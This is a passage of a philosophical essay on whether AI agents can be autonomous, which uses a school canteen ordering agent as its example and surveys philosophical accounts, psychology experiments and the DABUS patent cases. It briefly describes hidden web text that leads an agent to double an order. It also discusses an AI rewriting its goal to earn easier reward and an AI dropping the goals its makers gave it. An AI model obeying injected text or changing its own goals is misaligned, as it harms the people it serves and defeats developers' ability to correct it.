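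A more damaging objection is that the agent's responsiveness has strange gaps. Wheeler describes a network that had learned to recognise cars in photographs, but classed the pictures as "not cars" after researchers altered a few details too small for a human eye to notice. Language-model agents have a comparable weakness. If a supplier's web page contains hidden text telling any visiting agent to double its order, the agent sometimes obeys. The text gives the agent no reason to buy more chicken, and the resulting order fits no pattern that the cook could understand. Developers can make such failures rarer, so a machine can gradually come closer to meeting this condition.

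Ownership is more difficult. The canteen agent may apologise for a bad order, but it has no reputation among the staff that an apology could restore, and there is little reason to think it sees itself as a fair target for the cook's anger. Battaglia seems right about machines like this one. But to show that no machine could ever take part in such relations, she would need to do more than describe how people and present machines differ.

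### Control from within

Margaret Boden asked what would make one machine more autonomous than another. As Wheeler reports her view, an agent is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that control it, the more those mechanisms arose by themselves instead of following an outside design, and the more it can reflect on them and change them. Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking birds illustrates how order can arise by itself. Each virtual bird follows three rules: don't get too close to the others, don't get too far away, and match their speed. Although no line of the program describes a flock, the birds form one and steer around obstacles.

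The canteen agent has some autonomy on each count. Its notes about late deliveries make it behave differently from an identical agent at the next school, though the underlying model has not changed. The developer chose how to train that model but did not write the mechanisms that training produced. The agent can revise its notes and checklists but not the model. Developers could increase its autonomy on every count, and Boden saw no barrier in principle.

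Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires an agent to have its own life-plan, and he suggests how a machine might form and revise one. A life-plan depends on a person's desires, values and views about what is worthwhile. Some researchers think the brain updates these by Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of a hypothesis in light of new evidence. AI systems have used the same method for decades, but it fits beliefs better than values. Evidence that a supplier relabelled meat raises the probability that its other labels are false, but it is hard to say what evidence would change the probability that honesty matters. Wheeler also leaves open what would make a plan the agent's own, unlike the canteen agent's plan for the term, which is the cook's.

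The biologist Francisco Varela looked for autonomy in all living things. In a cell, chemical reactions build a membrane, and the membrane keeps those reactions together. In Wheeler's summary, such a system is autonomous because its own activity maintains the boundary that makes it a single thing and determines which outside disturbances it can respond to and survive. The canteen agent does nothing to keep itself in existence. Technicians replace its hardware, the school pays for it, and it would order the chicken the same way if it were due to be deleted the next day. Engineers might one day build a machine that produces and maintains itself. But a bacterium already does this without having any values, so such a machine could still fall far short of the autonomy of a patient who weighs an operation and refuses it.

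### Could an AI change its final goal?

*Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) argues against an assumption made by many writers on the long-term risks of AI, that a machine could never choose its own ends. These writers reason that a rational agent judges every option by its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake. Abandoning that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent would always see doing so as a mistake. In Nick Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips becomes far more intelligent than any human but keeps that goal, and converts the universe into paper clips.

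In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put the argument into mathematical form and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a certain way. Suppose that the canteen agent earns one point for every healthy lunch and can provide 300 a day. It then discovers that it could rewrite its goal to earn one point for every minute that passes, or 1,440 a day. If it judges the future by its present goal, the rewrite is worth nothing, because the rewritten agent would have no reason to order lunches. If it judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, the rewrite is worth 1,440 points a day, so it makes the change. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what the modification will do and judges the result by its current goal.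 Whether an agent that maximises a score will keep its goal therefore depends on its design.

Even an agent of the harmless design might give up its goal under pressure. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a case in which a more powerful AI that can read the paper-clip maker's code orders it to adopt preserving ecosystems as its new goal. If refusing would lead to fewer paper clips than obeying, the agent's original goal gives it a reason to adopt the new one.

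Neither of these agents becomes autonomous by changing its goal, because one drifted to an easier target and the other gave in to blackmail. For Totschnig, the change must come from the agent's own understanding, and he offers two arguments that such a change could happen.

According to Totschnig, one way an AI could determine its own goal is by reinterpreting what the goal means. An AI told to make paper clips might decide that a bent piece of wire is not a paper clip if there is no paper left and no one to use the clip. It would then stop long before it had used up the world's paper and people. More exact wording would not prevent such reinterpretation, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, and theories change. But counting this as the AI determining its own goal seems too generous. If a school asks its cook for healthy food, and the cook uses less salt after reading new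 medical advice, the cook is still doing what the school meant.

His other argument is that an AI with a general understanding of the world would know that a goal is worth pursuing only if some value supports it. It would therefore examine the goal its makers gave it, and drop that goal if it recognised no value behind it. This is the stronger argument, but it assumes that an agent which understands that goals need a justification will also be motivated to drop those that lack one. People can understand ethics and still cheat others, and philosophers have disputed for centuries whether moral understanding brings motivation with it. Segerdahl (2022), who edits a research ethics blog, suspects more generally that writers in this debate assume future AI should be pictured in the image of human intelligence, and argue only about which image is right.

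The machines Totschnig had in mind in 2020 were narrow, such as self-driving cars that could learn nothing outside road traffic. Agents built on language models have much wider knowledge, and developers train many of them to refuse certain requests. If the cook told the canteen agent to falsify the allergy labels, it might well refuse, which looks like judging a goal by a value. But in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) summarises Totschnig as holding that a system's values control any change in its goals. The canteen agent acquired its values from its developer's training, so if it is a problem for goals to come from outside, the same problem applies to its values.

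### Trained values and upbringing

Many people conclude that an AI agent's programmed or trained goals can never be its own, because they come from a company. An older version of this worry was about people. Kant wrote that if God had arranged the causes of everything people do in time, and people were nothing beyond that, a human being would be an automaton like those built by the eighteenth-century inventor Jacques de Vaucanson. It might be conscious and feel spontaneous, and most of the causes of its movements might lie inside it, but the highest of them would still be in "a foreign hand".

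The usual reply is that people don't choose their genes, parents or first language either. List points out that if free will required control over everything that formed one's character, no human would have it, and that no judge requires such control of a defendant. This reply answers the objection as stated, because if an outside origin were enough to disqualify a machine, it would disqualify every person too.

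But people do distinguish between upbringings. One girl's parents might belong to a sect that punishes questions, while another's teach her their religion but let her read what she likes. Both girls get their values from outside, but most people would have more doubts about whether the first girl's values are her own. The second girl has several sources that disagree, so she can use one to criticise another. A language model also begins with the writing of millions of people who disagree, but a single company then decides which of the resulting tendencies to strengthen.

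The second girl can also grow up and leave. Her parents cannot directly restore the beliefs they gave her, whereas a developer can retrain a model whenever its values drift. The problem here is who controls the values now, not where they came from. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats present control as decisive, testing whether anyone retains authority over an agent and disregarding where its goals came from. That goes too far in the other direction, because if the school closed and everyone forgot to switch off the canteen agent, it would keep ordering chicken with no one in charge, but its values would be no more its own than before.

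A narrower objection still stands, because someone else controls the canteen agent's values and the agent has little independent basis for questioning them. Companies could change both facts by building and running such agents differently, but a developer has good reason to keep the power to correct a system whose values turn out to be dangerous.

### Accounts that ask for less

Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. The cook takes this stance when she expects the canteen agent to order early before a public holiday because it "knows" that deliveries will stop. For Dennett, any system that people can predict usefully and in detail this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, and agency requires nothing more. He added that human beings consist entirely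 of mindless cells, so having mindless parts cannot rule out agency in a machine.

List builds an account of free will on this idea, though he treats successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency is. A system has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through those goals and beliefs. List argues that even deterministic software can have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level of description. A complete description of every circuit in the computer leaves only one next step. But the description "an agent that is comparing three suppliers" fits many circuit states, which can lead to different orders, so more than one order is possible at the level at which people explain choices.

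One could also say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 21 degrees. List excludes thermostats and chess computers because a purely mechanical explanation of them works just as well. He would include a system so complex that nobody could in practice explain it without mentioning its goals. One difficulty is that this test depends partly on the state of research. If scientists learned to explain every one of the canteen agent's orders from its circuits, List's evidence for its free will would disappear even though the agent had not changed.

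The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that such systems do nothing until a person prompts them, and so act only as junior partners of the humans who start and supervise them. List compares the systems to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant part of the time. He adds that a drone guarding a coastline for months and dealing with threats nobody had specified in advance would have long active periods and could fairly be described as taking the initiative.

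In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined agency without reference to mental states. They count a system as an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its own state without a direct outside trigger) and adaptable (experience can change the rules by which it operates). *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that this leaves out goals, and adds a fourth condition, normativity, from theories of minimal agency, which try to state the least that any agent must have. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) requires only that a system adapt its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. Leonard Dung's account, described in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile that rates a system on several dimensions,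 including goal-directedness and independence.

The canteen agent and a chimpanzee both do well on most of these accounts. List thinks it plausible that great apes have free will in his sense but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. The permissive accounts describe what it takes to make choices, while those of Kant, Frankfurt and Christman describe what it takes for a choice to express values that the chooser has made her own. A machine can therefore meet the conditions of the permissive accounts but not those of the others, without either group being wrong.

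### The European Group on Ethics

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, wrote in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) that autonomy in the ethically relevant sense can "only be attributed to human beings". The group usually put "autonomous" in quotation marks when applying it to technology.

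The group gives two premises for its conclusion that no artefact, "however advanced and sophisticated", can be autonomous in the sense in which people are. It defines autonomy as the capacity of "human persons" to set their own norms and choose their own goals, and it observes that the mental processes behind this capacity typically involve self-awareness and acting on one's own reasons and values. If the conclusion follows from the definition, the group has stipulated it, since the definition already limits autonomy to humans. If the conclusion depends on self-awareness, the group also needs the premise that no machine could be self-aware, which it doesn't defend. Kant, whose idea of self-legislation the definition echoes, was less restrictive. Benossi and Bernecker explain that he meant the moral law to hold for all rational beings, of which humans were only one kind.

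The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies then infers that machines cannot have the moral standing of persons because they are not autonomous. This inference also needs more support, since newborn babies cannot choose norms for themselves and nobody concludes that they lack human dignity. In practice, the group demands that people be able to intervene meaningfully in decisions about human beings. That demand rests on the dignity of the people concerned, so it would hold even if some future machine were autonomous.

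The table applies each account to the canteen agent, and then to machines in general.

| Account | What it requires | Canteen agent today | Any possible machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | Binding oneself by a law of reason | No evidence | No observation could show it |
| Frankfurt | Wanting to be moved by the desires that move one | Probably not | Possible |
| Christman | Undistorted acceptance of how one's values arose | Not shown | Possible, but hard to verify |
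| Fischer and Ravizza | A process that responds to reasons and is one's own | Responds in part; no ownership | Disputed; Battaglia says no |
| Boden | Control shaped by experience, self-generated and open to reflection | In part | Yes, by degrees |
| Wheeler | A life-plan of one's own that one can revise | No | Open |
| Varela | Producing and maintaining oneself | No | Possible |
| Totschnig | Setting one's own final goal | No, though it may refuse some goals | Yes, if its intelligence is general |
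| Dennett and List | Behaviour best explained as an agent's choices | Probably yes | Yes |
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | Yes, if its notes count as part of it | Yes |
| European Group on Ethics | The self-legislation of human persons | No | No, by definition |

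## Why do people attribute autonomy to machines, and what follows when they do?

No existing machine is autonomous in the way people are, according to the stricter philosophical accounts. Yet drivers say that a car "decided" to brake, and office workers say that a chatbot "refused" to help. People do this partly because of anthropomorphism, which means describing or treating something that isn't human as if it were. Anthropomorphism doesn't always involve attributing autonomy, since someone can name a lawnmower without believing that it chooses when to mow. But some of the features that make a machine seem human also make it seem to act by itself.

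### What prompts the attribution

One reason people attribute autonomy to machines is that machines can behave unpredictably. In *The age of machine autonomy?*, Bächle describes "autonomous" as a common label for computer systems that can behave in ways nobody foresaw. When a robot vacuum cleaner does what its owner expected, she can explain its behaviour by the button she pressed. If it leaves the kitchen half done and heads for the hall, that explanation no longer works, and she may say that it "wanted" to do the hall first.

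The vacuum cleaner also moves towards a goal, which makes it easier to describe as wanting something. Bächle calls humanoid robots with social features the most autonomous artificial agents because they can connect with their surroundings in more ways than software can. That ranks machines by how richly they interact rather than how independently they work, so a humanoid that greets hotel guests from a script would rank above a trading program that nobody supervises.

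Conversation strongly prompts people to respond socially to a machine, even one without a body. *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* lists interactive language among the most noticeable cues that trigger social responses, along with names, voices, gestures and humanlike pictures. In the 1960s, a chatbot called ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) uses the term "ELIZA effect" for the human expectations that people bring to such programs, and notes that users still thank their chatbots. Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people rated voice agents that sounded polite as more trustworthy and considerate, even when the content was the same.

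Unlike the other things that lead people to see machines as autonomous, names and marketing are chosen by someone, often someone with an interest in the result. The manufacturer of CyberKnife, a radiotherapy robot, describes its treatment as "autonomous but delivered under human supervision". *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* says that some businesses call AI systems "employees", and predicts that companies that sell or use AI agents will look for ways to avoid liability for them.

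### Politeness to computers

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers aren't people. Under their theory, Computers Are Social Actors, people do this because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially. *Talking body* summarises some of the supporting experiments, in which people rated a computer more favourably when it was labelled a teammate and preferred computers that flattered them.

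The founding experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to a computer. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, gave the participant a test, and then praised its own teaching. Some participants rated the computer's performance on that machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. People tend to give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about himself than when someone else asks about him. The participants seemed to extend this courtesy to the computer. Those who answered on the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, and those who answered on the other gave it 4.5. Each group had only ten people.

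Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants and found no difference, with an average of 5.7 on both machines. Her sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. She suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and emails, so a computer that taught and praised was new to them. She also acknowledges that modern participants may have been polite on both machines because they assumed the two shared data.

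The 1994 result may also have been partly chance, since groups of ten often produce large differences. Novelty does not clearly explain the mixed results of later studies either. Heyselaar counts a talking navigation system as novel in 2005, when researchers found the effect, but a text chatbot as no longer novel in 2003, when they did not.

Current chatbots give far richer social cues than a 1994 desktop computer did. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the theory will apply to them, both because of these cues and because chatbots are still an emerging technology. The evidence for the theory is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated most of an earlier experiment on company chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still increased people's sense of a social presence, but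 the effects were generally smaller than in the original, and it had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, which holds that frequent users of such machines may develop separate habits for dealing with them.

The claim that everyone responds socially to computers, whatever their experience, has therefore not held up. There is better support for the narrower claim that voice and conversation can prompt social responses. We can infer little from either claim about whether people see machines as autonomous, because a person can thank a chatbot out of habit and still believe that it does only what its developer built it to do.

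### Hospital staff and the CyberKnife

People who work closely with a machine do not settle on one view of its autonomy either. Dahlin (2023), in *And say the AI responded?*, observed hospital staff using the CyberKnife, whose robotic arm moves around a patient and aims radiation at a tumour from many angles. One engineering classification ranks it just below the highest level of autonomy, higher than any other surgical system.

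A medical physicist whom Dahlin calls John objected when she suggested in an email that the machine's tasks were autonomous to some extent. He told her it was "just a machine over which we people are in total control". Yet when he showed her how he prepares a treatment, he said that the system considers all the available beams, finds the best solution and determines each beam's angle, shape and dose. John cannot work out the plan himself. If the software's plan sends radiation through a healthy organ, he gives the software an altered copy of the tumour with the difficult part cut off and runs it again. But when Dahlin asked who had made the plan, he said without hesitation that he had.

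His colleagues in the control room also described the CyberKnife inconsistently. George, a radiotherapist, said that it would not even know whether a patient was in the room. Anna, another radiotherapist, said that it sometimes "wanders off and acts on its own". John insisted that the robot never makes mistakes and blamed an accident in France on human error in the programming. Anna explained that it can mistake a scar for the target, and that she then uses the mouse to drag the live image back into place.

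Dahlin concludes that staff grant the machine autonomy when they need it to do its share of the work and deny it when the question is who is in control, rather than recognising autonomy as a fixed property of the machine. However, some of the staff's statements are compatible. John sets the goals and limits while the software selects the beams, so the software can have considerable machine autonomy without authority over the treatment. Verbs such as "know" and "consider" may also be just shorthand.

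That explanation does not cover everything John said. He took credit for a plan he could not have calculated, and he told Dahlin that he would not feel safe if the machine were doing more than running a program. Denying that it did more seems to have reassured him. He also blamed people rather than the machine for the accident in France, which is the reverse of the scapegoating Chiodo describes. Dahlin's account rests on what a few staff told a visitor, so it cannot show how common such shifts are.

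### Two sets of experiments on responsibility

Two research teams published experiments in 2026 on how an AI's autonomy affects judgements of responsibility. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave each of about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three stories in which an AI hacks accounts at a fictional bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. In the low-autonomy story, a user tells the AI to get money by breaking into the accounts. In the medium story, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses hacking. In the high story, he mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI forms both the goal and the plan.

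Participants rated how far the AI and Brown had each caused the losses and deserved blame, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Story | Cause: AI | Cause: Brown | Blame: AI | Blame: Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: Brown chose goal and means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Medium: Brown chose goal, AI chose means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High: AI chose goal and means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The gaps between the AI and Brown were moderate to large when divided by how much they varied among participants. The gap in causation was 0.52 in the low story, 0.69 in the medium and 0.58 in the high, and the gap in blame was 0.96, 0.48 and 0.44.

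Carro and Lagnado interpret the reversal between the low and medium stories as an effect of autonomy, but Brown's conduct also changes. In the low story he is a "malicious user" who orders a crime, and in the medium story his request is innocent, so participants had reason to blame him less whatever they thought of the AI. From the medium to the high story, the AI's autonomy increases while Brown remains innocent, and the ratings hardly changed. Participants still gave him 49 points of blame for having talked about his campaign.

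A further experiment, which swapped the roles, gives better evidence. When a human carried out an AI's order to hack the bank, participants gave the human 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for an AI that had carried out the same order from a human. Participants may have thought that a person could refuse and an AI could not, though Carro and Lagnado did not measure this directly.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied how people assign responsibility when nobody knows which party was at fault. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read about a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, made by a two-member team at a lender. The team was either an employee and an AI system or two employees. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two members, with higher scores placing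 more of it on a particular employee.

That human received between 7 and 14 points more when paired with an AI than when paired with a colleague. In the second study, which had 602 participants, the average was about 65 with an AI and 51 with a colleague after the team falsified clients' financial information (a standardised difference of 0.71). After a filing error, the averages were 65 and 54 (a standardised difference of 0.60). The effect also appeared when participants imagined themselves in the team, though it was small in the first study, which had 302 participants (48 against 41, a standardised difference of 0.24).

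Participants in the second study also saw the human as more autonomous than the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues calculate that perceived autonomy accounts for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI's presence raised the responsibility assigned to the human. In the fourth study, how much of a mind participants saw in the teammate did not explain the effect. The result for autonomy is suggestive, but the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, and asked about it after asking about responsibility. Someone who had just blamed the employee might have rated her as freer in order to be consistent.

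The two teams made different comparisons, which may explain why their findings seem to disagree. Carro and Lagnado told participants that the AI had chosen the crime, and in two of their stories it drew more blame than the human. Nyilasy and colleagues left open who had done what, and found that an AI's presence increases human responsibility. Both results fit the idea that people assign responsibility to whoever seems freer to choose, and assume that this is the human unless told otherwise. A direct test would be to tell participants in the lending study that the AI had broad authority and the employee had to follow its advice. Nyilasy and colleagues expect that the effect might then reverse.

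The scenarios leave out much that would matter in a real bank. Participants did not learn whether the employee had time to check the AI's work or permission to overrule it. The lending sliders did not include the manager who bought the system or the company that built it. When Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer to the medium story, participants held Brown less responsible, but their ratings of the AI changed little. Both teams recorded what people said about invented cases, not whom they would sue or dismiss. Neither team tried to establish who should be blamed.

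### The DABUS patent cases

Courts have had to decide whether attributing an invention to a machine has legal consequences. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for patents in several countries on a flashing emergency beacon and a food container based on fractal geometry. He said that his AI system, DABUS (short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience"), had invented both without his direction. He asked the patent offices to list DABUS as the inventor and himself as the owner.

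In the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), a single judge ruled that an AI system could be an inventor under Australian law. He reasoned that "inventor" can refer to a person or a thing that invents, that some inventions have no human inventor, and that nothing in the Patents Act excludes a machine. He added that refusing patents for such inventions would work against the Act's aim of promoting innovation. However, he considered DABUS, the system in the case, only "semi-autonomous" and held that it could not own a patent, because only a human or another legal person can.

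In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), five judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously reversed the earlier ruling. According to Allens' *Australia clarifies its position on AI inventorship* (2022), they concluded that an invention must arise from the mind of a natural person and that the right to a patent must ultimately come from that person. Thaler had argued that he owned whatever DABUS produced, as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. The patent office had already rejected this comparison because the Act requires a patent owner who isn't the inventor to derive title from the inventor, whereas a tree's owner doesn't receive the fruit by transfer from the tree.

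Thaler lost everywhere else except South Africa. *Why We Should Recognize AI as an Inventor* (Bayındır and Danaher, 2025) reports that the UK Supreme Court, a US federal appeals court and the European Patent Office's Boards of Appeal all required a human inventor. Thaler did not claim to be the inventor, and in Australia both sides agreed that he wasn't, so there was no human from whom the right to a patent could come.

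Bayındır and Danaher warn that this gives people a reason to hide what their machines do. They cite the computer scientist John Koza, who has suggested that he and his team obtained patents in their own names for inventions that an AI had created. Bayındır and Danaher would name the AI as inventor and give the patent to a person or company, without granting the AI any moral status. *The recognition pathway* makes a more cautious proposal, which keeps inventorship and liability with humans and treats the AI's contribution only as evidence of how the invention came about. It offers these limits in answer to the objection that giving an AI any credit would make machines legal persons by stealth.

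The law grants rights to people partly because they are autonomous, so calling a machine autonomous can seem to give it a claim to rights. *Autonomous AI* (2023) addresses this worry by separating two legal concepts, Person Autonomy and Machine Autonomy. Under this distinction, proof that DABUS worked without direction would establish only Machine Autonomy, and a court would need some further reason to give it rights. The distinction would also help against the argument that an advanced robot should be responsible for harm in place of its designer or operator. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022) reject that argument in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* as theoretically wrong and practically inadequate. The distinction would not have settled the DABUS cases, because the Australian judges of 2021 and 2022 agreed that a machine could not own a patent but disagreed about whether it could be an inventor.

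### Does the word mislead?

The case against calling machines autonomous is that people draw false conclusions from the word. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that people tend to picture an autonomous agent as setting its own agenda, free from outside constraints, including ethical ones. They think this picture is more of a threat than the machine itself. A buyer could make a different mistake and assume that an "autonomous" machine can look after itself.

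Defenders of the term can reply that engineers have given it a narrow meaning. *Governance of artificial agency and AI value chains* (2025) adopts a definition from defence and cybersecurity research, in which autonomy results from delegating a decision to an authorised entity that may act within set boundaries. The definition includes the caveat that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. Other technical terms also have everyday meanings, and people don't assume that a computer's "memory" is like a person's. Bächle adds that the word helps engineers, politicians and the public talk to one another, because they know, or think they know, what it means.

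That last advantage is also the defence's main weakness. A technical term is harmless among readers who use its technical definition, but the public knows "autonomous" from ordinary use. Specialists do not always agree on a definition either. Dahlin heard about a meeting to draft international guidelines on medical technology that uses AI, where experts spent much of their time arguing over terms such as "autonomy".

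There is still little evidence that the word itself causes harm. Carro and Lagnado's medium and high stories included the word "autonomously", but they also changed what the AI did. A cleaner test would give drivers the same car and manual, with "autonomous" on half the covers and "automated" on the rest. There is some evidence that the way an AI is described matters. When Carro and Lagnado presented the AI in the medium story as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, Brown's rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although his request was just as innocent.

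Using "autonomous" in the engineering sense is therefore defensible in a document that defines it, but a poor choice in a brochure that doesn't. The manufacturer's description of CyberKnife treatment as "autonomous but delivered under human supervision" is reasonable by engineers' standards. But a patient could not learn from it that staff prepare the beam plan in advance, that the arm adjusts its aim as he breathes, or that a radiotherapist can pause the treatment. All three could be explained in a leaflet without the word "autonomous".

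## Does giving a machine more autonomy leave people with less?

Using the same word for people and machines makes it easy to suppose that autonomy can pass from one to the other. Prunkl cites a 1997 paper on vehicles that described a "transfer" of human autonomy to autonomous systems. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Floridi and Cowls compare six prominent statements of ethical principles for AI and condense 47 principles into five, one of which is autonomy. They observe that people who adopt AI willingly give up some of their power to decide, and they warn that human autonomy may suffer as artificial autonomy grows. Later philosophers have argued over this warning.

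To protect human autonomy, Floridi and Cowls propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people should keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves. People may hand over a decision when they have a strong reason, such as better results, but they should be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. They also say people need to know how the AI would act in their place before they choose.

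Formosa takes the warning to mean that whenever a person delegates a decision to an AI, the person loses some autonomy and the AI gains some. Floridi and Cowls wrote only that this "may" happen, and a year earlier, in *AI4People* (2018), they and their colleagues had called the relationship between the agency people enjoy and the agency they delegate "not zero-sum". Other writers come close to Formosa's strict reading. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* states that the more autonomous a system is, the more human control people cede. At each step up the paper's five-level scale, the system decides more about which functions to run, when and how, until it writes and runs its own code. But a person can give up some of this control over the machine while gaining control over the rest of her day. The same paper accepts that an agent that guides a blind user through busy staircases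 could give that user more freedom.

### Prunkl's argument

Prunkl denies an inherent trade-off between machine autonomy and personal autonomy. She first distinguishes the two, but different properties can still affect each other, so she then considers each dimension of personal autonomy in turn.

AI can damage people's authenticity by showing them manipulative content tailored to them, or strengthen it by helping them think through a complicated decision or notice a bias. Prunkl argues that the outcome depends on the system's design and on how and where people use it, not on how independently it runs. For example, a misleading advertisement does the same damage whether a program or a marketing assistant picked it.

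For the external dimension, Prunkl gives an example without machines. Sarah is unusually busy, so she asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and tells him to choose what he wants. He buys what he likes or what he thinks she needs. Sarah asked him freely and doesn't have to eat what he brings. Prunkl concludes that people keep their autonomy when they delegate a task, as long as they do so voluntarily and with informed consent. She thinks the same reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI.

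She accepts that autonomous systems sometimes reduce people's autonomy. An automated loan decision can close off an applicant's plans, and a recommendation algorithm can keep people on a social media platform longer than they would approve of on reflection. But she claims that the systems' own autonomy is not the cause. If bank clerks applied the same loan rule by hand, the applicant would lose the same options.

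The check works less well for the recommendation algorithm. No company could employ enough people to choose the next video for every viewer, so machine autonomy makes the harm possible on that scale, even if the autonomy isn't what makes it harmful. Prunkl also lists the unpredictability of some AI systems as a source of risk, and systems that choose their own steps are harder to predict. Her argument therefore shows that more machine autonomy doesn't have to mean less human autonomy, but one could still often fall as the other rises.

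### Changing the example

Sarah's case is easy because she could have shopped for herself, she can tell John to stop, she knows him, she still knows how to shop, and asking him was her idea. Her autonomy may depend on any of these conditions.

Suppose first that Sarah has no alternative to relying on John. Prunkl considers this case and replies that dependence is not in itself a loss, since everyone depends on electricity and on other people. She judges dependence by whether it is legitimate and morally defensible. It also helps to ask whether the arrangement itself reduced Sarah's options. If she has broken her leg, the injury reduced them, and John brings her food she couldn't otherwise get. If the only shop in town now serves only professional shoppers like John, the new arrangement has taken away her option of shopping for herself. This reduces her autonomy in the external dimension,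 though her values are as much her own as before.

If Sarah cannot cancel, the loss is again external, and its size depends on how long the arrangement lasts. Being unable to call John back from one trip hardly matters, but if she could never stop him, she would no longer control what she eats. This would no longer count as delegation, because, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* puts it, transfer without retained authority "dissolves delegation". The exception is a limit that Sarah sets for herself, such as telling John to ignore any later pleas for chocolate because she is on a diet. Floridi and colleagues call this "self-nudging", compare it to setting an alarm clock, and consider it the only form of nudging that preserves autonomy. Such a limit can serve her own values even if she can't lift it on impulse.

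By telling John to "choose what you want", Sarah accepted that she wouldn't know which yoghurt he would pick. But she may not know how he chooses either. Suppose a cereal company pays him for every box he buys. She agreed to rely on a friend's judgement without knowing he was paid to favour one company, so her consent was not informed. At first the loss is external, because her cupboard fills with things she would not have chosen. After a year she may come to prefer that cereal because it is always there, and then her authenticity has suffered too. To give informed consent, Sarah needs to know how John decides and whose interests he serves, but she doesn't need to know about every purchase.

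Suppose instead that after five years Sarah has forgotten how to shop. She still has the formal right to dismiss John and take the task back, but she has lost much of the practical ability to do it because she can no longer plan a week's meals or tell a fair price from a bad one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents weakens the skills people need to oversee them. Sarah's loss is mainly external, but it would extend to authenticity if she no longer knew what she liked to eat.

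How much this matters depends on the skill. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) uses "domain-specific autonomy" for the capacity to govern oneself within a particular area of skill. Sarah could lose it as a shopper but keep it as a nurse. Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* examines the fear that outsourcing such tasks makes people less capable. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) report Danaher's view that the answer depends on the task's role in a person's life and on how far she may need to cope without help. They add that one should also consider whether the loss spreads to other areas of her life.

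Finally, Sarah's brother might hire John because he thinks she eats badly, and John might happen to buy exactly what she would have bought. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites research by Adam and colleagues suggesting that people feel more in control when they start the delegation themselves, and may resist when the technology starts it. But a manipulated person can also feel entirely in control, so feeling in control is not the same as being autonomous. In this case Sarah loses the decision about who shops for her, which is an external loss, and her brother fails to treat her as an adult who can run her own kitchen.

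Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that such well-meant interference must meet at least four conditions. The person would otherwise suffer substantial and preventable harm, the interference is very likely to prevent that harm, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no less restrictive measure would work. Interfering with a weakness for frozen pizza would probably fail the first condition. Interfering because of a dangerous nut allergy might meet it, but if Sarah only needs a reminder to read the labels, hiring John fails the fourth because a reminder is less restrictive.

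John chooses the groceries alone in every version, yet Sarah's autonomy is greater in some than in others. This supports Prunkl's view that the conditions of delegation matter more than the independence of whoever does the task. The version in which Sarah forgets how to shop slightly supports the opposing view, because she gets less practice as John does more without her.

### A fixed stock of decisions

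A strict trade-off would need a fixed number of decisions to share out. If people make H of them and machines make M, and the total N never changes, then

H + M = N

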